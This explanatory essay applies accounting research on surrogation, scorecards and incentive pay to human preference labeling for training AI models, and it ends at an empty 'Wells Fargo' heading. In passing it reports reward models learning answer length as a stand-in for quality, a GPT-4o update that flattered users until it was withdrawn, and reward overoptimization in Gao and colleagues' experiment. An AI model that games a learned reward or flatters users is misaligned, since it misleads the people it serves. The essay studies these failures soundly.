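# When Human Raters Reward the Measure Instead of the Goal: What Research on Scorecards and Incentive Pay Implies for Preference Labeling

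## What is surrogation, and where do measures enter the rating of AI answers?

Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. The usual example is a company that wants satisfied customers. It can't observe satisfaction directly, so it runs a survey and tracks the score. A manager who surrogates treats the score as satisfaction itself. Suppose this manager can spend the same money either on repairing a fault that annoys customers but that the survey doesn't cover, or on a friendly greeting, which it does cover. The manager would pick the greeting even with no bonus at stake, because a higher score looks like happier customers.

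Accounting researchers have studied surrogation in managers since 2012. Annotators, also called raters, have a similar job. They judge the answers of AI systems such as ChatGPT, and developers train the systems on those judgements. The developer wants to know which of two answers is more helpful and true. To decide, the annotator has instructions, the two texts with their visible length and layout, and sometimes a list of criteria. Few studies have looked for surrogation in annotators directly, so much of what we can say about them is a prediction from studies of managers.

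### From Ijiri's surrogates to surrogation

The idea of surrogation is older than the word. In a 1975 book on accounting measurement, Yuji Ijiri, an accounting theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the name "surrogates" to things that convey information about something else. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) quotes his argument that figures "have no utility in themselves" apart from representing the state of other things. Every sales figure is a surrogate in this sense, and there is nothing wrong with using one. The trouble starts when someone mistakes the measure for the goal it was meant to serve.

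Ijiri also cared about which surrogates people can trust. Glover, in *Yuji Ijiri* (2018), describes what Ijiri called a "hard" measure, one that is difficult to manipulate because it is based on verifiable facts that can be measured in few acceptable ways. Hardness seems to offer little protection, though, against someone who honestly mistakes the measure for what it represents. The word count of an AI answer is very hard in this sense, but a rater can still confuse it with thoroughness.

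Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this mistake surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. Firms turn their strategy into performance measures, and ideally managers see these as imperfect proxies for an intangible goal, which the paper calls the strategic construct. Managers who surrogate "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". A follow-up by the same researchers, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), adds an earlier step, in which managers lose sight of the goal before they act on the measure. Only the second step is visible from outside, so much of the later research tries to infer people's state of mind from their choices.

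Akinyele's own definition is narrower, covering only the measures on which the firm pays the manager. Choi and colleagues studied pay in their 2012 experiments, but their definition does not require it. This wider definition is more useful for annotators, because a rater who favours long answers may well earn nothing by doing so.

### The balanced scorecard and the incentive plan

One of two management devices that recur in this research is the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures meant to express a firm's strategy. Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992, and thousands of organisations adopted it over the next fifteen years. Kaplan's *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* (2010) explains that it keeps financial results as the ultimate outcome and adds three perspectives, which are customers, internal processes,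 and learning and growth. Under each heading the firm writes down objectives, measures, targets and initiatives. The scorecard therefore lists goals beside their proxies, and a manager who surrogates in effect ignores the objectives and looks only at the measures. Kaplan traces the device back to General Electric, where a staff group in the 1950s proposed one financial and seven non-financial measures, including public responsibility and the balance between short-range and long-range objectives. The scheme never took hold in the company's management and incentive systems. Courts later convicted several GE units of price-fixing, and their managers blamed corporate pressure for short-term profits.

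An incentive plan is a rule that ties pay to one or more measures. A plan might add a bonus for every point by which the survey score beats a target, whereas a fixed salary stays the same whatever the score. A firm can show its managers a full scorecard and pay them a flat wage, or pay a bonus on a single number without using a scorecard. Gibbons and Kaplan, in a paper for the *American Economic Review*, note that most economic models of performance measurement deal with agency problems (how to get an employee to act in the employer's interest), whereas real managers also use measures for many purposes besides pay. This leaves open whether merely displaying a measure can lead people to pursue it instead of the goal.

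### Goodhart's law and gaming are different things

The most familiar idea in this area is probably Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

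Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and a goal, which can break even when nobody confuses the two. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. The paper sorts these effects into four types. In the most basic type, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise, so anyone who selects cases with a high *M* selects partly for high *G* and partly for lucky noise. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case two points above average on the measure is expected to be only one point above average on the goal.

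Surrogation, by contrast, is about how a person treats the measure. It can be harmless for years if the survey score tracks satisfaction well. It becomes harmful when the score stops tracking satisfaction, partly because a person who no longer distinguishes the two has no reason to check whether they still match.

Gaming means deliberately raising the measure for reward while knowing that it is not the goal. A common example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant repeat with a warning that it may not be historical. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the bounty, knowing that this did not reduce the number of snakes.

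The accounting literature does not always distinguish gaming from surrogation. Akinyele describes university teachers who raise grades towards the end of a semester because they know that student evaluations will count in their own review, and calls this surrogating evaluations for teaching quality. As described, this looks like gaming, because the teachers know what they are doing and why. A second example in the same paper fits surrogation much better. Auditors must follow an audit program, a list of procedures, and some come to regard completing the program as a good audit, when it is only the minimum. Annotators with a long instruction document are in a similar position to these auditors.

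Gaming and surrogation need different fixes. Removing the reward for a measure takes away a gamer's reason to pursue it, but someone who has surrogated may keep pursuing it anyway.

### How a preference becomes training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a model learns from the comparisons. Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that developers use these comparisons as a proxy because no one can state human preferences as a formula to optimize. The method therefore relies on a measure even before any annotator starts work.

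A developer typically buys preference data from a vendor. Once they have a contract, the two sides agree on guidelines, the written instructions that define "better". Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. OpenAI published a well-known example for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The vendor then supplies the annotators, who are professionals for the most popular models. On a contract of around $500,000, the labels might arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early labels than the later ones, while both sides are still clarifying the instructions.

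The annotator then sees a prompt and two answers, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. With either scale, developers commonly reduce the mark to a single bit, A or B, before training. That bit doesn't record why the annotator preferred an answer or how good the answer was in absolute terms. The chosen answer only had to be preferred to the other, and both may be wrong.

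The developer then trains a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a score. The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

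$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't account for why annotators chose an answer. Suppose two answers are equally good and annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4 points in favour of the longer answer. This example is made up, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets and that reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality.

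In the last step, the developer trains the model itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the labels matter because the model then repeats, in every conversation, whatever the labels reward. Lambert describes an example in *Lecture 9* of a course that goes with the textbook. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks overpowered the other training signals, and the model began to validate nearly anything, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The update had looked good in offline tests, but OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

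But some failures at this stage don't start with human confusion. Lambert also describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which a large reward model stood in for the true goal and labelled all the data, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As training against the small models went on, the scores they gave kept rising, while the large model's scores peaked and then fell. This is Goodhart's law, and it occurred without human annotators. A trained model that performs badly is therefore weak evidence of surrogation, and detecting surrogation requires examining the labels.

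### How much of this do people still do?

People do less of the rating of AI answers than they did, but nobody outside the labs can say how much less, and Lambert's textbook says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of a person, started as an experiment and, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, became the default. Price explains most of this shift. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI one costs less than a cent. Some labels need neither a human nor an AI judge, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Yet the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research favours giving the hard cases to people and the bulk to AI.

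Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. Surrogation would be an exception, because if many annotators fixate on the same feature, the error does not average out as a developer buys more labels.

AI judges often score answers using a rubric, a list of separate criteria that frequently have points attached. The publisher Manning, summarising the textbook's chapter on synthetic data, describes rubrics as a way to turn hard rules and graded principles into a nearly checkable training signal, and adds that people remain essential for setting objectives and building benchmarks. A person who writes the rubric for a medical question, giving two points for a dosage limit and one for advice to see a doctor, chooses the measures before any answer exists. The risk of losing sight of the goal therefore moves from the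 annotator to the reward designer, the person who writes the reward function, rubric or guidelines.

### Measures of the answer and measures of the annotator

An annotator can meet two quite different kinds of measure, and the manager research does not map onto both in the same way.

Some measures describe the answer itself, such as its length, its formatting (headings, bullet points), and the individual items of a rubric. They stand for the goal of a helpful and true answer, roughly as the survey score stands for satisfaction. Annotators' pay usually doesn't depend on these measures. If raters rely on them anyway, surrogation may be the reason, but the longer answer may also have been better. A conflict pair distinguishes these explanations. It consists of two answers, where the one that is better on the measure is worse on the goal, such as a long answer with a false claim and a short correct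 one.

Other measures describe the rater. A vendor can check how often a rater agrees with reference labels, which are judgements that someone trusted made in advance, and how many comparisons the rater completes in an hour. These measures stand in for careful judgement, and pay or further work can depend on them, so they are the closer match to a manager's bonus measure. They leave room for gaming as well as surrogation, since a rater may hurry or try to guess the reference label instead of considering which answer is better.

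The two kinds can also reinforce each other. If the person who wrote the reference labels was biased toward long answers, a rater who wants a high agreement score has a reason to choose the longer answer even when they know the shorter one is right. That rater is gaming the score. A colleague who sincerely mistakes length for quality is surrogating, but gives the reward model the same label.

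## How do experiments tell surrogation from chasing a bonus?

A manager may pick the option with the higher score for reasons other than confusing the score with the goal. The firm may pay a bonus on the score, which gives the manager an incentive to raise it. Or the manager may be unable to observe the goal directly and reasonably infer it from the score, since a good survey result is fair evidence of happy customers. An experiment on surrogation has to rule out both explanations, and the accounting studies vary considerably in how well they do this.

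### One choice under four arrangements

Suppose a manager must choose between two projects, and the firm has made clear that it wants satisfied customers. Option A raises the survey score by 8 points and real satisfaction by 3. Option B raises the score by 5 and satisfaction by 6. How the firm pays and what the manager can see determine what an onlooker can learn from the choice. In the table, any bonus is $1 per point.

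| Arrangement | Bonus for A and B | If the manager picks A | If the manager picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay, satisfaction visible | None | Probably surrogation | The manager has kept the goal in view |
| Pay on the score, satisfaction visible | $8 and $5 | Incentive, surrogation or both | The goal mattered more than $3 |
| Satisfaction hidden, fixed pay or pay on the score | None, or $8 and $5 | Could be plain inference | The manager knows something else or distrusts the score |
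| Pay on satisfaction, satisfaction visible | $3 and $6 | Surrogation strong enough to cost $3 | Could be concern for the goal or for the money |

The third row is easy to overlook. If each survey point has corresponded to half a point of satisfaction in the past, a manager who sees only the scores should expect 4 points of satisfaction from A and 2.5 from B. Choosing A is then the right decision given what the manager knows, even though it turns out badly. If an experiment shows people the measure but hides the goal, researchers can't distinguish those who reason this way from those who confuse the measure with the goal.

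Confusion also comes in degrees, which makes the pay comparisons harder to read than the table suggests. Let *s* be the share of the manager's concern for satisfaction that has slipped over to the score, so that *s* is 0 for someone who sees the difference clearly and 1 for someone who treats the score as satisfaction itself. Let *v* be what a point of satisfaction is worth to the manager in dollars, and *b* the bonus per point of the score. An option that raises the measure by *M* and the goal by *G* is then worth

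$$V = v\,[(1-s)\,G + s\,M] + b\,M$$

With the numbers above, A beats B when

$$s > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2v}$$

Suppose three managers have *s* at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each values a point of satisfaction at $2. Under fixed pay the cut-off is 0.5, so two of them pick A. A bonus of $1 per survey point lowers the cut-off to 0.25, and all three pick A. If the firm instead pays $1 per point of satisfaction, the cut-off rises to 0.75 and only the most confused manager picks A. The number who pick A changes with the pay scheme even though each manager's understanding stays the same.

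So a rise in measure-chasing after the firm adds a bonus does not by itself show that the bonus made anyone surrogate. The strict tests have the opposite problem, because they can miss real surrogation. For example, the manager at 0.3 somewhat confuses the measure with the goal, but this doesn't show under fixed pay.

### Pay on one measure and pay on several

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. They based their prediction on attribute substitution, in which people answer a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, someone asked whether a decision will satisfy customers may instead judge whether it will raise the score, which is easy if the score is on the page. One number can replace the goal more easily when a firm pays on that number alone than when it pays on several measures of the same goal. The researchers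 therefore expected the most surrogation when pay depended on one measure and less when it depended on several, and the results matched both predictions.

That comparison has a weakness if the second measure changes which option pays more. In the example, the second measure might be repeat purchases, which A raises by 1 point and B by 6. If the firm now pays 50 cents per point on each measure, A earns $4.50 and B earns $5.50. A manager who cares only about money switches from A to B, and an observer might conclude that using several measures reduced surrogation, even though this manager had never confused the measure with the goal. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing a second measure on which A also gains 8 points and B gains 5. A then keeps its $3 lead, and if fewer people pick it, the reason must be how they regard the measures.

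Two further checks by Choi and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than the main comparison. In one they removed the incentives, and in the other they changed them so that maximizing the measure meant giving up money. People still favoured the measure in both cases, even where this worked against the strategy. These checks correspond to the first and last rows of the table, where bonus-seeking can't explain a preference for A.

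Removing the bonus is the weaker of the two checks, because someone who has spent several rounds raising a score for money may carry on out of habit. A group that never had the bonus would show whether this matters. Habit is a less convincing explanation when participants lose money by continuing to raise the score, although one who misunderstood the new pay rule would make the same choice as one who had surrogated.

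People showed some surrogation without any pay tied to the measure, and tying pay to a single measure increased it. Tying pay to several measures made that increase smaller, but this doesn't show that using several measures would reduce the surrogation that was there without such pay. A developer who pays annotators by the hour gives them no added incentive to prefer long answers, so any surrogation they show toward length would be the kind that occurs without pay tied to the measure.

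### When the measure is only on display

*Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing a measure can be enough to cause surrogation. Managers surrogated on a measure that the researchers had simply given them, with no bonus attached, even when the managers knew that it counted no more and no less than other measures towards their pay. *Surrogation* (2018), apparently an earlier version of the same work, connects the risk to the purpose of measurement, which is to give abstract objectives a more concrete form.

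The result rules out the simplest incentive explanation, but a display experiment may not be able to rule out inference. A manager who changes course after seeing a new measure may have learned something real about the goal from it, or may have taken the display as a hint about what the firm cares about. Telling people that the measure has no special weight in their pay makes the hint weaker, but a manager could still reason that the firm wouldn't bother to measure something unimportant.

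The worked example suggests a cleaner test. One group would see only the satisfaction figures, 3 for A and 6 for B. Another would see the same figures plus the survey scores, and everyone would earn a flat wage. The second group doesn't need the scores, because it already knows each option's real effect on satisfaction. If more people choose A in the second group than in the first, seeing the scores has drawn them away from the goal. Some of them might still suspect that the experimenter wants high scores, so the instructions would have to state the goal plainly, and a question at the end should check that people remember it.

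Another problem with experiments that don't pay on the measure is that a wrong choice may have no consequences for the participant. Economists have long debated whether people behave the same way when the stakes are hypothetical. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, shows that the usual comparisons of real and hypothetical stakes don't identify the bias that matters in most modern experiments. Suppose that with real stakes, 30% of people choose A when they can't see the score and 50% do when they can. With hypothetical stakes, the figures are 20% and 60%. The average is 40% either way, so stakes seem to make no difference, but showing the score has twice the effect when the stakes are hypothetical. To learn how strongly a displayed measure affects real decisions, a researcher would need to compare the effects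 rather than the averages.

Chao and Larkin (2026), in *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, found that giving people a target produced very little cheating by itself. Cheating rose substantially when the researchers raised the pay for each extra unit or framed the target as a comparison with other people. Displaying a measure was enough to produce surrogation in the study by Black and colleagues, whereas cheating mostly required a further reason to want a high number. This is roughly what one would expect if surrogation and cheating are different things. The contrast is only suggestive, because cheating means breaking a rule, which most people are somewhat reluctant to do, while choosing a higher-scoring project breaks no rule.

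The social-comparison result also suggests that fixed pay does not remove every incentive to raise a score. Participants who believe that others will see their scores may want to raise them out of pride, even if they don't confuse the score with the goal. An experiment that relies on fixed pay should therefore also keep the scores private. The same problem would arise at a labeling vendor that pays all its raters the same hourly rate but posts a ranking of them.

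### The water-treatment experiment

Akinyele gives the most detailed account of how pay changes such choices, and also illustrates how hard the choices are to interpret. Eighty workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, stood in for managers, and 84% of them had more than five years of work experience. Each imagined being general manager of a city water plant that wanted to cut costs by changing the chemicals it used. A consultant had proposed nine alternatives. All met the quantitative standard for water quality, but the participants also read that lower-quality water could seriously affect the very old, the very young and people in poor health.

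The participants saw the cost savings and the loss of water quality for each of the nine options. Half of them received a fixed payment of 100,000 units of an experimental currency, worth $5. The other half received 20% of the savings their choice produced, so each additional 100,000 units of savings earned a participant another $1.

The experiment also varied the organisation's culture by telling some participants that the city council was controlling and rigid, and others that it was flexible and adaptable. Akinyele expected people to surrogate more under the controlling council, on the theory that they would focus on the numbers and fail to notice anything else, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness.

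The dependent variable was the number of the chosen option, with a higher number counting as more surrogation.

| | Controlling council | Flexible council | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.85 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| 20% of savings | 7.20 | 6.76 | 6.98 |

The bonus moved the average choice by 2.42 options, or about one standard deviation (*F* = 20.22, *p* < 0.001). The pay scheme accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in choices not explained by culture or by the interaction between pay and culture. The described culture had no detectable effect on choices (*F* = 0.90, *p* = 0.345) or on the effect of pay (*F* = 0.02, *p* = 0.891).

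Akinyele concludes that people on the bonus surrogated more. But the bonus grew with the savings, so a participant who understood the risk to the water and wanted the extra money would choose the same option as one who had lost sight of the risk. This is the problem in the second row of the earlier table. The study does avoid the problem in the third row, because participants were given the quality figures and did not have to infer quality from savings. It lacks a condition in which the option with larger savings did not also earn the larger bonus, which paying some participants according to water quality would have provided.

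A memory test might have helped too. If inattentional blindness was the cause, people on the bonus would not have noticed the loss of water quality and should have trouble recalling it afterwards, whereas people who weighed the loss and took the money should remember it. The study tested whether participants understood their pay scheme and the council's culture, but it reports no test of whether they noticed what would happen to the water.

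A more basic difficulty is that cost savings don't stand for safe water the way a survey score stands for satisfaction. A city can want both low costs and clean water, and the council in this scenario did want to save money. Picking option 7 may express a view about how much quality to give up for how much saving, without any confusion of the measure with the goal. The culture descriptions add to the difficulty because the controlling council wanted the largest savings regardless of the consultant's warning, as long as the water met the standard, while the flexible one also wanted managers to consider the warning. Someone who chose greater savings under the controlling council might just have been following orders.

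The fixed-pay group doesn't give a clean baseline either. If people chose among nine options at random, the average would be 5 and the standard deviation about 2.58. The fixed-pay group had an average of 4.56 and a standard deviation of 2.47. With only 39 people, that is not reliably different from random choice. They may have thought hard and disagreed about the right balance between cost and safety, or some may have clicked on anything, since every option paid them $5. Either way, we can't tell from the average how much an unconfused manager would have been willing to save.

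The failure to find an effect of culture is also weak evidence. With about 40 people in each group, the data are compatible with a controlling culture raising the average choice by as much as one and a half options. Participants did notice the descriptions, since their average rating of the statement that the council was controlling and rigid was 6.35 in one group and 2.58 in the other. Akinyele suggests that they may not have internalised the culture, or that the immediate effect of the payment outweighed it. The second explanation seems quite likely, because participants had to answer a question about their own pay scheme correctly before they could continue to the case.

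Some of these objections are weaker under Akinyele's own definition, which allows that managers may surrogate consciously because they have no reason to look beyond the measure that determines their pay. If deliberate pursuit of a bonus counts as surrogation, the experiment did find more of it. But the term then also covers gaming, and the finding gives no reason to expect the behaviour to continue once the bonus stops. For annotators, the safe conclusion from this experiment is that online workers respond strongly when their pay depends on a number.

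### Asking people what they believe

Experimenters can record people's beliefs as well as their choices. In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, Bentley (2019) distinguishes distorted decisions from surrogation, the mistaken belief that a measure reflects reality better than it does. Bentley notes that earlier research had found both in people whose pay depended on an imperfect measure.

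*Let Me Explain!*, an article in Strategic Finance, gives an example of distorted decisions. A firm wants fast and reliable solutions to all technical problems, and it counts how many tickets its support technicians close per shift. Technicians who work on improving their count instead are engaged in what the article calls operational distortion, a form of gaming. Nobody can tell from the count alone whether a technician also believes that closing many tickets is the same as good support.

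A question about beliefs can separate surrogation from chasing a bonus even while the bonus is in force. The manager in the earlier example, who knows from past data that each survey point has gone with half a point of satisfaction, can be asked how much satisfaction would rise if the score rose by 10. A manager who is gaming the score can answer 5 and still choose A for the money. An answer of 10 means that the manager has equated the score with satisfaction. Answers in between can be used to estimate how far the manager has confused them, which a single choice between A and B can't show.

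This method has its own weaknesses. People who have just taken a bonus may exaggerate how good the measure is to justify themselves, so the experimenter might want to pay for accurate answers. A manager can also state the correct number and then ignore it in the next decision. And chasing a bonus may lead to surrogation, if people who begin by gaming a measure gradually come to believe in it. Recording beliefs before, during and after the bonus could show whether the bonus confused people or they were already confused.

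### How independent is the evidence?

Much of the core evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Tayler (2026), *Curriculum Vitae*, lists the 2012 experiments on pay, the 2013 study of managers who choose their own strategy, the 2022 study of measures on display, and a 2024 brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, which linked longer response times to less surrogation. Tayler worked on all four with a changing set of co-authors. The studies may therefore share materials, design habits and ideas about what counts as surrogation, and a quirk in any of these could show up in all of them, though the overlap is no reason to think the findings are wrong.

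Akinyele, who is not part of that group, describes the result as confirming the 2012 finding about pay, but the study is a follow-up with a different task, not a replication of the original experiments. It supports the claim that paying people on a measure shifts their choices towards it, which few people would have doubted. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that people favour a measure even without a bonus, or when doing so leaves them worse off. That claim matters most for annotators on flat pay, and it rests largely on the checks by Choi and colleagues and the display experiment by Black and colleagues. A successful replication by a separate group, with fixed pay and the real effect on the goal clearly visible to participants, would add more than another experiment with a bonus.

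Bentley worked separately on the 2019 study, but Tayler now lists a joint working paper with Bentley and others, *On Surrogation and Operating Distortion*. The people who know this research best are evidently still working out how confused beliefs relate to distorted decisions.

### Which arrangement is an annotator in?

Annotators often work under the third arrangement, in which they can't see the goal. A rater who compares two answers about an obscure point of tax law may be unable to find out which is correct. The longer answer cites more rules and considers more exceptions, and in the rater's experience such answers have usually been better, so preferring it may be a sensible inference. If the longer answer is wrong, the developer gets a bad label, but that label isn't evidence that the rater confuses length with quality.

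To test for surrogation, a developer would have to move the rater into the first arrangement. The developer could show the rater a conflict pair, identify the false claim in the longer answer, pay the same for either choice, and not score the label for agreement with a reference. If the rater still prefers the longer answer, neither money nor missing information can explain the choice. The guidelines must also make clear that correctness matters more than thoroughness, because a rater who was told the opposite would only be following instructions.

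## What happens with scorecards and bonus plans in working organisations?

Annotators judge someone else's work, so they are more like supervisors who rate subordinates than like the managers in the surrogation experiments, who mostly chose between projects. Accounting researchers have studied such supervisors for longer than they have studied surrogation, both in experiments with balanced scorecards and inside real firms. The research on firms also covers the false accounts at Wells Fargo, which are the best-known story about surrogation but a poor example of it.

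### Supervisors lean on measures they can compare

Advocates of the balanced scorecard recommend that each unit of a firm choose measures that suit its own strategy. Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The balanced scorecard*, tested whether the people who rate those units use these measures. Their participants, 58 MBA students according to a summary by Eileen Taylor (2004), rated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each manager had a scorecard of sixteen measures with targets. Eight measures, such as return on sales and customer satisfaction, were the same for both divisions. The other eight were specific to each division, such as sales from new stores for one and catalogue sales for the other. Only the common measures affected the ratings.

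When raters compare two people or divisions, they tend to give more weight to the measures both share, which researchers call common-measure bias. Weiler (2020), in *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, traces it to a 1974 study by Slovic and MacPhillamy, who asked people to estimate students' grades. Both students had a score for English skills, but one also had a score for quantitative aptitude and the other had one for the need to achieve success. People gave more weight to English, and neither feedback nor money changed that. The usual explanation is that unique measures take more mental effort to compare. A rater can easily compare two figures for return on sales, but has to work out whether 10% above target on new-store sales is better than 6% above target on catalogue sales. Some caution about the second comparison is reasonable, since one target may have been easier than the other, but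 it is unreasonable to ignore the unique measures altogether, because the firm chose them to fit the division's strategy.

This bias isn't quite surrogation, because nothing in the ratings shows that people mistook return on sales for good management. But raters can evidently give too little weight to other evidence just because one measure is easier to compare, even when they are judging someone else's results. An annotator can always compare two AI answers on length and layout, but a false claim about a drug interaction may appear in only one answer, with nothing comparable in the other. If annotators behave like the business students, they will give length too much weight and the false claim too little. This is a prediction, since the scorecard experiments did not involve AI answers.

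What raters know about the goal seems to matter a lot. In *The balanced scorecard*, Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004) confirmed the bias toward common measures and also examined measures linked to the unit's strategy. Evaluators relied more on the linked measures than on the common ones when they had detailed information about the strategy, and did the reverse when they didn't. Weiler reports that Humphreys and Trotman (2011) found the bias went away only when evaluators had the detailed information and every measure on the scorecard served the strategy. Annotators may be in the same position as the uninformed evaluators if their guidelines list criteria without explaining what each is for.

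### A missed target is harder to ignore

Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, suspected that the differences in the original experiment had been too small for participants to take into account. In Lipe and Salterio's materials, strong results averaged 10.6% above target and weak ones about 6.5% above, so even weak results were favorable. Gagne and colleagues reused the clothing company but set results at 20% above or 20% below target. They had 38 usable participants, who were MBA students and senior accounting majors. The average ratings they gave, out of 100, were as follows.

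| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

These raters did not ignore the unique measures, which changed their ratings by an average of 13.5 points (*p* = 0.004), compared with 8.7 points for the common measures (*p* = 0.056).

The two experiments may still be compatible. Gagne and colleagues changed both the size of the differences and whether managers missed their targets, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which change mattered. They also gave both divisions the same pattern of results, so no participant had to decide whether one manager's lead on a common measure outweighed the other's lead on a unique one. An annotator faces that kind of decision with a conflict pair. One plausible explanation for both findings is that raters notice glaring faults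 but overlook subtle ones. An annotator might then catch a dangerous dosage in a long, well-organised answer but miss a wrong date.

Telling people to consider everything has had disappointing results. Weiler trained some participants for three minutes on the value of using every measure on a scorecard. Afterwards they said they were giving more weight to non-financial measures, but only the weight they put on financial measures predicted how their ratings changed. A second experiment with a hands-on exercise had much the same result. So an annotator who sincerely reports putting accuracy first may still be choosing on length, and a developer would have to check the annotator's actual choices. Experience may help more than a short course. Weiler cites Krumwiede and colleagues (2013), who found that people who had often evaluated staff were less prone to the bias, and that feedback on which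 measures predicted future performance reduced it.

### Numbers from records and numbers from people

Raters also seem to trust a figure more when it comes from a record than from someone's judgement. Dai, Kuang and Tang (2018), in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, attribute this to "lay scientism", a belief that information from non-human sources is more scientific. They cite an earlier study that compared stereos on power, a technical specification, and richness of sound, a rating from personal experience. Most people chose the more powerful stereo, although they expected to enjoy the richer sound more.

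In their first experiment, 71 managers on a business course in China rated the heads of two distribution centres. One head had beaten the targets by an average of 10.3% on two measures from company records, such as the use of warehouse space, and by 4.9% on two that a vice president had scored, such as handling emergencies. The other head had these margins reversed. The researchers told everyone that the vice president's scores had been about as accurate and reliable as the records, which removed the most obvious good reason to prefer the records. The head who did better on the measures from company records still received an average of 82.51 points out of 100, against 80.77 for the other.

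A gap of 1.73 points is nearly trivial on a 101-point scale, but it could matter more in preference labeling, where developers usually keep only which answer won. The gap varied between managers with a standard deviation of 6.28. If it followed a normal distribution, about 61% of managers would prefer the head with the better records, when the split should be even. A reward model trained on such a split would score the preferred option over 0.4 points higher. This conversion is rough, since some managers may have given both heads the same rating.

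The second experiment is a cleaner test with weaker results. The measures in the first differed in more than their source, since warehouse space is also easier to picture than handling emergencies. So Dai and colleagues used one measure, innovation, and changed where it came from. When a vice president scored it, the head who did better on innovation received 1.79 points less than the other. When it came from project records, that head received 1.90 points more. But there were only 40 managers, and the difference between the two conditions was not reliable (*p* = 0.066 on a one-sided test, or roughly double that on a two-sided test).

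For annotators, the equivalent would be trusting a citation count over their own sense that an explanation is muddled. Dai and colleagues add that showing both managers together may have made the contrast between objective and subjective measures more noticeable, and preference labeling also shows both answers together.

### What supervisors do with discretion

Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) followed a scorecard bonus plan for several years at an international retail bank they call Global Financial Services. The plan let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some measures on the scorecard, considered factors that were not on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually gave up the scorecard. These problems arose even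 though real supervisors know their subordinates and have to live with the consequences of a rating, which might make them better raters than participants in a twenty-minute exercise.

The weights supervisors chose are more informative than the complaints. They favoured financial measures over non-financial ones, and measures with targets over measures without. Someone using the scorecard to infer how well a branch was really doing would be expected to give extra weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results. The supervisors did not, though they may not have known which measures those were. For financial and customer measures, they also preferred objective figures to subjective ones. This may have been sensible because, as Dai and colleagues note, favouritism can make subjective figures less reliable in such settings.

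Discretion worked better at the four large global firms in *The Role of Subjectivity in Mitigating Incentive Contracting Risks*, a study by Lillis, Malina and Mundy based on 38 interviews. Supervisors there looked at how a subordinate had achieved a good number and marked the result down if the method had hurt the firm's broader goals. They gathered information from other departments and sometimes from clients, and in three of the firms a panel of managers then challenged the ratings.

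The panels changed only a minority of ratings, but Lillis and colleagues argue that the checking was still valuable because it gave the firms more confidence in the numbers. But if a supervisor investigates a sales figure and finds nothing wrong, the bonus record is the same as if the supervisor had copied the figure without thinking. A researcher with only the payroll data could easily mistake the careful supervisor for one who had surrogated.

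### Wells Fargo

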